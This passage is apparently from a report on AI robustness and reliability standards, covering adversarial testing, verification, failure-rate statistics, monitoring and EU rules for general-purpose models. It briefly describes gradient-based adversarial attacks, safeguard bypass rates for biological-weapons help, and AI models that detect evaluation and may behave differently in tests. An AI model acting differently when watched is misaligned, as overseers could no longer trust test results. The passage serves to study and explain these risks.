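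The rule also rewards developers for making a model worse. If model A's developer lowered its score in normal conditions from 95% to 92%, the drop would shrink to 4 points and model A would pass, even though it would perform no better under disturbance. Calculating the drop as a proportion of the original score does not help, because model A still loses about 7% of its score and model B about 4%.

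A drop limit therefore also needs a minimum performance level that applies both in normal conditions and under the disturbance. With a minimum of 85%, model B clearly fails. Model A meets the minimum but exceeds the drop limit, so a hospital that insists on both rules can buy neither model. If the hospital would rather have model A than nothing, its drop limit was too strict.

Drop limits still have a use. A large drop is a warning that the system depends on conditions the hospital may not control, and the next change could cause a drop of more than 7 points. Staff who have learned to trust a tool at 95% may also be slow to notice that it has become worse. But if a system already meets the minimum, a drop should prompt questions, and it should never be the only criterion.

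A standard could put the minimum in its accuracy requirements instead. This matters for prEN 18229, where the European committee has put accuracy and robustness in separate parts. If the accuracy part sets a level only for normal conditions and the robustness part limits only the drop in performance, model B could satisfy the robustness part while performing worse than model A in all conditions.

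### When someone causes the disturbance on purpose

Changes to a scan can be accidental or designed to fool the tool. ISO/IEC's Part 3 draft puts both under robustness and counts deliberate manipulation as an in-domain problem. NIST's framework lists deliberate attacks under security. The AI Act also covers them under cybersecurity, in a different paragraph from robustness. CEN-CENELEC have drafted a separate standard, prEN 18282, to support the cybersecurity paragraph. They opened it for comment in May 2026 and expect to publish it in January 2027.

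The classification matters because testers look for accidents and attacks in different ways. For accidents, they sample likely disturbances and count the failures. If one noise pattern in a million makes the tool miss a collapsed lung, a test with 1,000 random patterns has only a 0.1% chance of finding one, and such patterns would rarely cause a failure in ordinary use. An attacker, however, can search for them deliberately. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, one of the methods in the Part 3 draft, calculates whether to brighten or darken each pixel to push the score towards the wrong answer, then changes them all slightly. A low failure rate under random noise is therefore no evidence that the tool can withstand an attack.

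A security tester must also decide what the attacker knows. An attacker with a copy of the model can directly calculate the most damaging change to an input, while one who sees only the model's outputs has to experiment or practise on a similar model. The draft of prEN 18282 has a clause on these assumptions. Part 3's short clause on measuring adversarial robustness includes only the error rate under a fixed maximum disturbance, with no assumption about the attacker's knowledge. Two testers could follow that clause and report very different error rates for the same model because they attacked it with different knowledge.

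A system can also pass a security assessment because of safeguards that don't depend on its output. The European draft groups its measures by whether they prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or control an attack. If a clinic alters scans to make patients look sicker and claim higher fees, an insurer's tool might misread every one. The insurer could still limit the damage by checking the files' digital signatures, even though the model alone would completely fail a robustness test.

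Results from attacks also go out of date faster than results from tests with scanner noise, because attackers adapt to the tool. Hu and colleagues point out that a model that passes today's tests may still be vulnerable to more sophisticated attacks. A sensible security standard would require testers to repeat their attacks with newer methods, but repeating rotation or blur tests on the same schedule would be wasteful.

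Treating attacks and accidents separately is reasonable, as long as someone tests for both. A quality team might leave manipulated images to the security team, while the security team assumes that image errors are a quality problem, so neither tests them. A provider can reduce this risk by stating, for every robustness figure, whether the tester sampled the disturbances or searched for the worst one.

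### How far proofs scale

A proof of robustness would cover every disturbance within its range, accidental or deliberate, but proofs are hard to obtain for large networks. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Because each unit has two modes, a network with 300 of them can have up to 2^300 combinations of modes. A *complete* verifier always reaches an answer given enough time. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that for some families of networks, the time any complete verifier needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of units. Incomplete verifiers are faster but sometimes cannot decide.

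The same paper calls it "invalid" to infer that a model is robust from a failed attack, because the attack program may have missed a counterexample by not searching in the right place.

Practical tools do much better than the worst case. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, which grew from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to eleven in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, first calculates a range within which the network's outputs must lie. If the range is too wide to settle the question, it splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. Each set of related problems may take at most six hours, so a set of 100 images allows 3.6 minutes per image. Even so, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues,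 2026) describes neural network verification as "an open problem".

The organisers also had to decide what counts as a proof, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while computers round them. A borderline counterexample may work in one program and fail in another that adds the same numbers in a different order. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules no longer let a counterexample that relies on the tolerance overturn another tool's proof, but borderline cases can still depend on the software. The same problem can arise when a hospital moves a network to cheaper hardware that rounds more coarsely. The Part 3 draft requires any assessment of such a change to account for the new arithmetic where applicable.

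Another approach is to design the network so that the proof is easy. Hu and colleagues use a *Lipschitz constant*, K, which limits the change in the output to K times the size of the change in the input. Suppose the tool flags a scan when its score is above zero, and a scan scores 0.5. If K is 1, no change to the scan smaller than 0.5 can reverse the decision.

However, the usual estimate of K multiplies the constants of all the layers. In a network with 50 layers, each with a constant of 1.2, the product is about 9,100, and the guaranteed distance shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.00005. Hu and colleagues avoid this by using only operations that never increase distances, such as rotations, which keeps K at 1 however many layers they add.

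Their networks have 1 to 2 billion parameters, while most earlier systems of this kind had 32 million or fewer. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they improved certified robust accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models. This largely answers the objection that proofs only work for toy networks. But a developer has to adopt the design before training, so a hospital cannot use it to certify a scan tool it already owns. *Veriphi* (2026) also notes that methods that train networks to be provable often sacrifice accuracy or scalability.

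### Whether one kind of robustness carries over to another

If robustness to small pixel changes also protected a system against other disturbances, larger proofs would do more to settle the dispute, and a single general test might be enough for every sector.

A proof by itself doesn't provide this. Hu and colleagues measure distance as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For the 512 by 512 scan, a certificate with ε equal to 1 covers turning one pixel from black to white, which is a distance of exactly 1. Making the whole scan 1% brighter changes 262,144 pixels by 0.01 each. That is a distance of 5.12, so the certificate doesn't cover it, although a radiologist would hardly notice the difference. A new type of scanner would probably change the image much more.

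A network might still cope with the brighter scan, but only a separate test can show this. Freiesleben and Grote, citing studies from 2017 to 2020, report that common defences against attacks tend to work only against certain attacks and may reduce performance in ordinary conditions. Attacks often transfer from one model to another. Newer defences may do better, but a provider that claims a general benefit should have to demonstrate it on disturbances that the model was not trained to handle.

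### What would settle the disagreement

Part of the dispute could be tested by experiment. A standards body could give ten independent testing laboratories the same scan tool and general standard. If most of them chose similar disturbances and reached the same verdict, the general standard would be specific enough. If some tested only random noise and passed the tool, while others tried a second scanner and failed the tool, the standard would need to name the scanner.

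A second study could follow products after sale. Researchers would score each product on a common set of disturbances, such as noise, blur and changes in brightness, and check whether the scores predicted which products' performance dropped in new hospitals or bank branches. If so, one list of disturbances could serve many sectors. There is only weak evidence that robustness to such disturbances carries over to new settings, which suggests that the scores would predict some failures and miss others.

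Neither study would determine how much degradation is acceptable, which someone with authority still has to decide.

Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered compromise. A general standard would define terms and principles, and sector documents would list the relevant disturbances. A public repository would collect recommended tests, and providers could suggest new ones. The Commission already moves in this direction in its request to the standards bodies, where it allows specifications for particular sectors and asks for at least a range of technical options when a standard cannot cover every purpose. The repository could be updated as new methods appear, but the providers' contributions would only be informative, so a company that followed them would not gain the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard.

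The layered approach is better, provided that the general layer imposes substantive requirements. It could require every robustness claim to state the target, the disturbances, their range, the permitted drop in performance and a minimum level of performance. Sector bodies would then need to set only the entries that providers have tended to get wrong. For chest scans, a short list of scanner types and a minimum sensitivity on each would prevent more missed cases than a longer definition of robustness.

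## Whether tests before release can show reliability in use

A chest-scan tool can meet a minimum sensitivity on every scanner type listed by a sector body before any hospital has bought it. But a hospital wants to know how often the tool will fail on new patients next year.

Many standards rely on tests before release to show reliability in use, and for good reasons. These tests put no patients at risk and let a certifier give every product the same cases, and buyers cannot wait five years for results before choosing a tool. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at the highest safety integrity level. But the standard also states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

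Other engineers hold that only a record of operation can show reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a software product's reliability depends on its environment, so the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. On this view, a test result is a prediction that may or may not hold in use.

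### How many failure-free tests support a claim

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of the cases it meets. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees n passes and no failures can claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below p if a system that failed at rate p would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

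(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so:

n ≈ 3 / p

Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 100 uses takes about 300 tests without a failure, and supporting one of less than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The same ratio applies to hours of operation.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
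|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

If one test fails, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, so supporting the claim of one in 10,000 would take about 47,000 tests.

The 95% is the chance that a system that fails once in 10,000 uses will fail the test, not the chance that a system that passes is good enough. If 100 developers each submit a system with that failure rate, about five will pass all 30,000 tests by luck. Good systems can also fail the test. A system that fails once in 30,000 uses, a third of the claimed rate, has only a 37% chance of passing. To have a 95% chance, a system's failure rate must be nearly 60 times lower than the claimed rate.

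In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Such strict targets can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

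Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a long run without failure says about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. A failure-free record supports a forecast for about the same length of time as the record covers, and not much longer.

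Testers can avoid these limits for some systems by running them faster than in real use. Butler and Finelli show that a system which acts once a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test, would need only about 16 months of testing for their target. A flight controller that handles ten inputs every second can't be tested faster than it flies. The scan tool is more like the once-a-day system. It could process 30,000 stored scans overnight, but if a radiologist needs two minutes to label each one, checking the answers would take 1,000 hours.

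### What the calculation assumes

The 3/p rule assumes that the tests are independent. If a developer tests the tool on 30,000 image slices from 300 patients, the tool will tend to succeed or fail on all of a patient's slices together. The results then provide an amount of evidence closer to that of 300 independent tests than 30,000.

It also assumes that testers draw the cases from real use, in the proportions in which they will occur. If a driverless shuttle completes 30,000 trips in dry weather, testers still know little about how it will perform in rain. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) also mentions AI models that can detect when someone is evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests than in use.

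A third assumption is that the system does not change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested. When developers fix a fault, they create a new version that the earlier results do not cover. Most fixes help, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no upper limit to the damage a bad one can do, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to become confident in a fix. The FDA's change control plans, which specify in advance what each update must pass, reduce this problem but do not remove it.

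Even if every fix works, testing before release cannot support very ambitious reliability claims. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command and control system whose developers kept removing faults. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Improvement slows because testing finds the frequent faults early, leaving the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

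The calculation also assumes that testers can tell a pass from a failure, which is often the hardest part for learned systems. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle, which judges whether each test passed, then mattered more. If there is a 5% chance that a simulator omits a fatal type of failure, running it a thousand times longer does not reduce that chance.

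They also rejected a common reading of their earlier paper as setting a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. For that reason, he expects standards not to make quantification an explicit objective, and he warns that developers who only follow a standard may then miss chances to reduce risk.

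### Adding what engineers already know

The 3/p rule does not use anything known about a system before the test. That seems wasteful if, for example, engineers have verified a simple emergency brake that works independently of the neural network. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how to take such knowledge into account without overstating it.

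An assessor states only a partial belief, such as being 90% confident that the failure rate is at or below some engineering target ε. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution of failure rates that fits this belief. If the system passes n tests without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is no worse than p is at least:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

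Here θ is the confidence before the test. The formula assigns the remaining probability, 1 − θ, to values just above p, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one.

An assessor's initial confidence can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. A study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that driverless cars would need 275 million miles without a death to support a claim of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) reports that an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than that rate needs only 69 million. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 273 million, so nearly all of the reduction comes from the initial confidence.

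That confidence needs its own evidence, such as the developer's record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, with no prior knowledge, the expected chance of another success after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten out of ten. However, applying this figure requires knowing that all ten products really met the target and that the eleventh resembles them, and a new kind of neural network may not resemble earlier products.

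The conservative method also requires much more evidence when failures occur. In one scenario with 43 deaths, an assessor needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as with other methods to make the same claim. This is a strength, because a method that only ever made approval easier would be suspect.

Zhao and colleagues reject the popular shortcut of extrapolating from the falling rate at which human safety drivers take over from test vehicles. They find such trends useful for planning but not for safety claims. The rate measures takeovers rather than crashes, and it may fall only because drivers have come to trust the car.

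### A sepsis model outside its developer's tests

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that scored patients' risk of developing it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, after hundreds of US hospitals had installed it. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

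The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. The researchers called this substantially worse than the developer's reported performance.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers said Epic, the developer, had not erred in its analysis. Epic and the researchers defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A hospital bills for sepsis after doctors have recognised it, so a model can do well against billing records and still be little help to a doctor who is trying to recognise sepsis early. More tests against the same codes would have measured the model's match with billing records more precisely, but would not have shown whether it helped doctors recognise sepsis early.

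The 2021 study covered one health system, so it could not show whether the model performed poorly elsewhere. A later study used more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022, and Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's performance varied between hospitals. A hospital therefore could not have relied on the developer's figure or the one from Michigan. It needed to test the model on its own patients, using a definition of sepsis that its doctors accepted.

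### What driverless miles have shown

Driverless cars have the longest operating record of any AI system that makes safety decisions in public, or at least the longest with a known mileage. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and reports that they drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for how much it drives in each part of a city. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

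| Analysis | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% lower |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any reported injury | 82% lower |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% lower |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Serious enough to report to police | 68% lower |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Any injury | 81% lower |

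The two injury figures agree closely, which is reassuring because IIHS had no stake in the result. But both analyses use crash reports that companies file with the federal government, and IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage, so the figures are not fully independent. Human drivers fail to report about a third of their injury crashes. Waymo corrects for this in its figure for all injuries but not in its figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments. If people under-report those crashes too, the uncorrected figures understate both the human crash rates and Waymo's advantage.

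The evidence on injuries is strong. By Waymo's figures, its cars had about three serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The evidence on deaths is still weak. At the rate in the RAND study, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even with no deaths over that distance, Waymo would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed. That rate is only a rough guide to driving on city streets, but Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. It cites instead a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is again a test before release, and its value depends on how accurately the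 simulator reproduces other people's reactions.

The record also shows how much reliability depends on the setting. IIHS found a crash rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above, though that figure is based on few miles. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and none of these cities gets much snow, so the figures provide little evidence of reliability in winter in a city like Chicago.

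Waymo combines miles from many versions of its software and hardware because splitting them by version would leave too few for each. The total measures the effect of the whole service so far, which a city council might want to know. It cannot show that a version released last week is safe, so Waymo relies on its tests before each release for that. Waymo's good record is evidence that those tests have worked, so the argument for a new version needs both the tests and the record.

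Nobody can make this comparison for most of Waymo's competitors. American companies must report crashes, but according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), most do not disclose how many miles they drive. Without the mileage, a reader can't tell whether ten crashes happened over a million miles, which would be alarming, or over 100 million, which would be excellent.

### Monitoring after release

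Standards and laws now try to combine tests before release with checks during use. ISO/IEC 22989, the AI terminology standard, includes continuous validation as a stage in the life cycle of systems that keep learning. Testers keep checking such a system against test data while it is in use, and may have to update the data as conditions change. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, and to report serious incidents to the authorities. Organisations that use these systems must monitor how they operate and pass on relevant information.

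These duties require monitoring but include much less detail about how to do it. Rao and colleagues examined that problem in NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. They held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers. The report sorts monitoring into six categories, which cover a system's functions, its infrastructure, its interaction with people, security, compliance and large-scale effects.

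For the scan tool, functional monitoring would track how many urgent scans it catches, operational monitoring would track whether the server stays up, and human factors monitoring would track whether radiologists still open flagged scans promptly. Most hospitals could start by monitoring the server, which is the easiest of the three to measure but provides the least information about missed disease.

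Workshop participants described a lack of trusted methods. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others said that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that public incident tracking depends heavily on news coverage. The report collects expert opinion and published work, so it does not show how often monitoring fails in practice.

### Failures that a monitor can miss

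Suppose the scan tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% after a hospital changes its scanners. In a year with 10,000 scans and 100 urgent cases, the tool misses 30 urgent cases instead of 10, and alarms drop from 585 to 565. Chance alone can easily move the alarm count by 40 in either direction, so tracking the alarm rate would not reveal the change.

Checking the alarms does not help much, because the missed cases are among the scans the tool did not flag. The hospital could ask a radiologist to reread a random sample of 500 of those scans. On average, the sample would contain about half a missed case before the change and 1.6 after it. Even after the change, one sample in five would contain none. Rereading several thousand scans would work, but it would take up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

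Software can instead monitor the inputs for changes, known as *data drift*. It would probably detect the new scanner at once, because the images have different contrast or noise, but it cannot determine whether the change matters. A harmless software update on the scanner might trigger the same warning, and hospital staff who receive such warnings every week will learn to ignore them. Rao and colleagues quote a description of correct labels after release as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Without those labels, a change in the data can justify an investigation but cannot measure failure.

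This hospital's best option may be to work backwards from diagnoses. Most patients with a serious collapsed lung will be diagnosed eventually, whether or not the tool flagged them. If staff look up what the tool did in each of the year's 100 cases, they will easily see a fall from 90 detections to 70. The results come late, though, and may leave out patients who went home and sought treatment elsewhere. The method also fails for conditions that doctors seldom discover without the tool.

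An increase in rare failures is hard to detect even if someone notices every failure. Suppose a certain crash occurs once in 10,000 scans and an update doubles the rate. A hospital that does 10,000 scans a year will then see about two crashes a year instead of one. It would need roughly ten years to detect the doubling with reasonable certainty, and by then it would have replaced the tool. A hundred such hospitals that pooled their reports could detect it in about five weeks. For rare failures, sharing data therefore matters more than how sophisticated any one hospital's monitor is.

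Some interventions make it hard to tell whether they were needed. If the shuttle brakes and nobody gets hurt, that does not prove that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that an assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, which depends on a model of how vehicles and people would have moved. Similarly, if doctors respond to a sepsis alarm by treating the patient early and sepsis never develops, the records may count a useful warning as a false one.

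Reliability assessments also depend on how detailed the records are. A log might record that a safety monitor failed four times in 50,000 decisions, but not whether it braked needlessly or failed to brake each time. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who tries to be cautious with such coarse data can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Recording the type of each failure takes comparatively little effort, at least when the designers plan for it before release.

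### Which claims each kind of evidence can support

Tests before release are enough for modest claims about a fixed version in a stated domain. To show that a tool detects more than 85% of urgent cases on one type of scanner, a developer needs a few hundred urgent scans. If the tool detects 270 of 300, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 86% to 93%. The labels must match what doctors mean by "urgent", and the scans must come from hospitals like those that will use the tool. When a claim is this limited and the test meets these conditions, requiring years of operation first would delay a useful product and add little knowledge.

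Claiming that a tool will work in a hospital unlike the test sites requires local evidence, as the sepsis model showed. The hospital can safely collect much of this evidence by running the tool in shadow deployment for a few months and comparing its output with later diagnoses. Only actual use can show whether the tool benefits patients.

For most products, neither tests nor early use will be enough to establish failure rates below about one in a million hours. Engineers then have to rely partly on the design, for example on a simple emergency stop that they can verify in the ordinary way. Building several versions of the complex part is a weaker remedy. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program, written by different programmers, on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they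 would have if their failures were independent. Neural networks trained on similar data could well fail together in the same way.

If too much doubt remains, a regulator can limit how many people depend on the system at first. Salako and Muhammad cite work on staged deployment, in which each period of safe operation justifies a somewhat larger next stage. The first users still face the risk. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that accepting a less demanding target early in a system's life is a social and political decision, and that engineers should not disguise it by overstating the technical evidence.

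Better records could settle part of the wider disagreement. Littlewood and Strigini complained that the industry had not collected evidence on how well its methods work, such as how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Regulators could require each developer to register a predicted failure rate and the intended conditions before release, and later publish the observed rate and the amount of use. If predictions for scan tools usually came within a few percentage points of the results in new hospitals, buyers could trust tests before release more. If predictions were often as far off as the figures for the sepsis model, a certificate based on such tests should expire unless the developer confirms it with data from use.

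## Whether the definitions fit general-purpose models and agents

A developer can predict how often the chest-scan tool will fail because the tool has one purpose and a stated domain of use. *General-purpose models*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have no single purpose or bounded domain of use. The AI Act describes such a model as displaying "significant generality" and being able to competently perform many distinct tasks. One person may ask a model to summarise a lease, and another to debug a payroll program or explain a rash.

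Most definitions of correct operation cannot be applied to a system that has no specific purpose or domain. Validation requires a specific intended use, and "helping people with lawful tasks" is too broad to test. Measuring accuracy requires a defined population of inputs. Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of questions about leases and 60% of questions about tax. Its accuracy is 88% if the tester asks four lease questions for every tax question, and 67% if the tester reverses the proportions. The tester has no basis for choosing either mix, because nobody knows what the model's users will ask.

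This is harder for *agents*, which are systems in which a model uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out many-step tasks without waiting for instructions. Testers can't calculate how well an agent will do on long tasks from its error rate on short ones, because real agents often notice and repair their mistakes, and sometimes build on an early mistake for hours. If errors were independent and any error ruined the task, an agent that got each step right 99% of the time would finish only 37% of its 100-step tasks.

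Spreadsheet programs, which existed before general-purpose AI models, also have no single purpose. Engineers who use one to design a bridge check the bridge calculation, and nobody certifies the program for bridge design.

### Assessing only the finished application

Regulators could treat general-purpose models like spreadsheets and assess only the applications that companies build with them. These applications have the details that testers need and that a general-purpose model lacks. A recruitment system, for example, has a purpose, a population of applicants and people it can harm, so a tester can measure its robustness, safety, reliability and effectiveness. Another product might use the same model to write birthday poems, where errors hardly matter.

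The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems largely work this way. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, including those on accuracy and robustness in Article 15.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines the difficulties such a provider faces. The researchers worked with software developers and compliance staff at a bank, and several employees of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo are co-authors. Their hypothetical system uses another company's general-purpose model, without further training, to extract information from CVs, score applicants and shortlist them. A recruiter makes the final decision. The paper turns Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into a checklist of questions for the provider.

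The provider is legally responsible for the whole system but depends on the model's developer for some information about the model. It can run many tests itself, such as submitting 1,000 CVs twice, changing only the applicant's first name from a man's to a woman's, and counting how many shortlisting decisions change. But it can't tell whether the developer trained the model on the same public CVs it is testing with, which would make the results look better than they should.

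The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them information about the model's capabilities, limitations, architecture and training data. The detailed list doesn't expressly include error rates, on CVs or any other task. The Act also calls for the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs, but a small recruitment firm has little bargaining power with a company the size of Google.

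A provider could avoid some of these problems by choosing another technology. Older recruitment systems counted weighted keywords shared by a CV and a job description. Punzi and colleagues describe these systems as comparatively transparent but poor at capturing meaning, so one might reject an applicant whose CV says "ran a team" when the job requires "management". Open-source models remove the commercial secrecy, but their inner workings are still hard to interpret.

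If missing information leaves a provider unable to explain its system, an employer may also struggle to oversee it, and a rejected applicant may get a poor explanation. The paper leaves empirical evaluation of the checklist to later work, so it doesn't show how often a missing answer from a supplier prevents a provider from complying.

### Adding duties for the model itself

If a general-purpose model marks down applicants who took parental leave, 500 recruitment firms using it might each have to discover this, and only the model's developer can retrain it. Some harms involve no regulated application, such as when a criminal asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack. Both problems are reasons to place duties on the model's developer.

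The AI Act has done this since 2 August 2025, at two levels. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The second level covers models with *systemic risk*, whose advanced capabilities could have serious effects across the EU, for example on public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by attacking them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

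The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter covers four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

A developer that signs the chapter first writes a framework that divides each risk into tiers, usually by what a model can do. One tier might be for models that can find and exploit weaknesses in well-defended networks without human help. Before release, the developer estimates which tier its model has reached, adds safeguards, and decides by its own written criteria whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also sends a report to the Commission's AI Office.

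This procedure doesn't need an intended purpose, because it starts from what the model could do, whoever uses it. But it has the same weakness as the ISO/IEC quality models, since the developer sets the pass mark. The AI Office can question the criteria, which is more scrutiny than a hospital gives its vendor's threshold, but it has no public standard to compare them with. Signing the code does not give a presumption of conformity, because only a harmonised standard can do that and none exists for these duties.

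### How "safety" changed its meaning

In product standards, safety mostly concerns injuries caused by a malfunction or poor design, whereas in the Code of Practice it covers dangerous capabilities, misuse and loss of control. A model that gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent has not malfunctioned. It has high functional correctness, and it would be safer if it were less accurate.

The older method of reasoning backwards from harm still works for misuse, but estimating probabilities becomes much harder. Unlike the failure of a pressure vessel, misuse involves people who look for weaknesses in the safeguards and keep trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, reports that for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.9% of attempts get past the safeguards against helping with biological weapons. If attempts were independent, someone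 who made 50 of them would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once. Neither percentage is the probability of harm, because getting an answer is still a long way from building a weapon.

Governments have dropped the word "safety" from the names of the bodies that do much of this testing. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

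NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute (ANSI, *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems*, 2026) until June 2025 (Schlenoff, *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives*, 2026). In a March briefing, NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas as the adoption of AI in the American economy, the use of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries.

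The tests have changed less than that list suggests. CAISI still evaluates models for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Some of the work NIST credits to CAISI, on attacks against agents, dates from January 2025, five months before CAISI got its current name. The clearer additions are political and commercial. CAISI now evaluates Chinese models, including how much they repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives, and plans projects to lower barriers to AI adoption.

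NIST's research consortium changed similarly. It began in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and is now the NIST AI Consortium, with more than 280 member organisations. In March 2026 NIST listed a "re-envisioned" consortium among its plans, and Schlenoff reports that NIST expanded the consortium's scope in May. Its priorities are measurement science, innovation and adoption.

A company that advertises testing by one of these institutes is therefore making a narrow claim. The tests may show that its model gives little help to someone planning a cyberattack, but they don't measure whether the model treats job applicants fairly. CAISI also has agreements to share results confidentially with developers, so buyers may never see them.

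### Writing new standards for agents

NIST has also concluded that agents need their own standards. Schlenoff, who heads its AI research, measurement and standards division, calls governance designed for predictive AI "brittle" when applied to agents, and notes that no consensus standards for agents exist yet.

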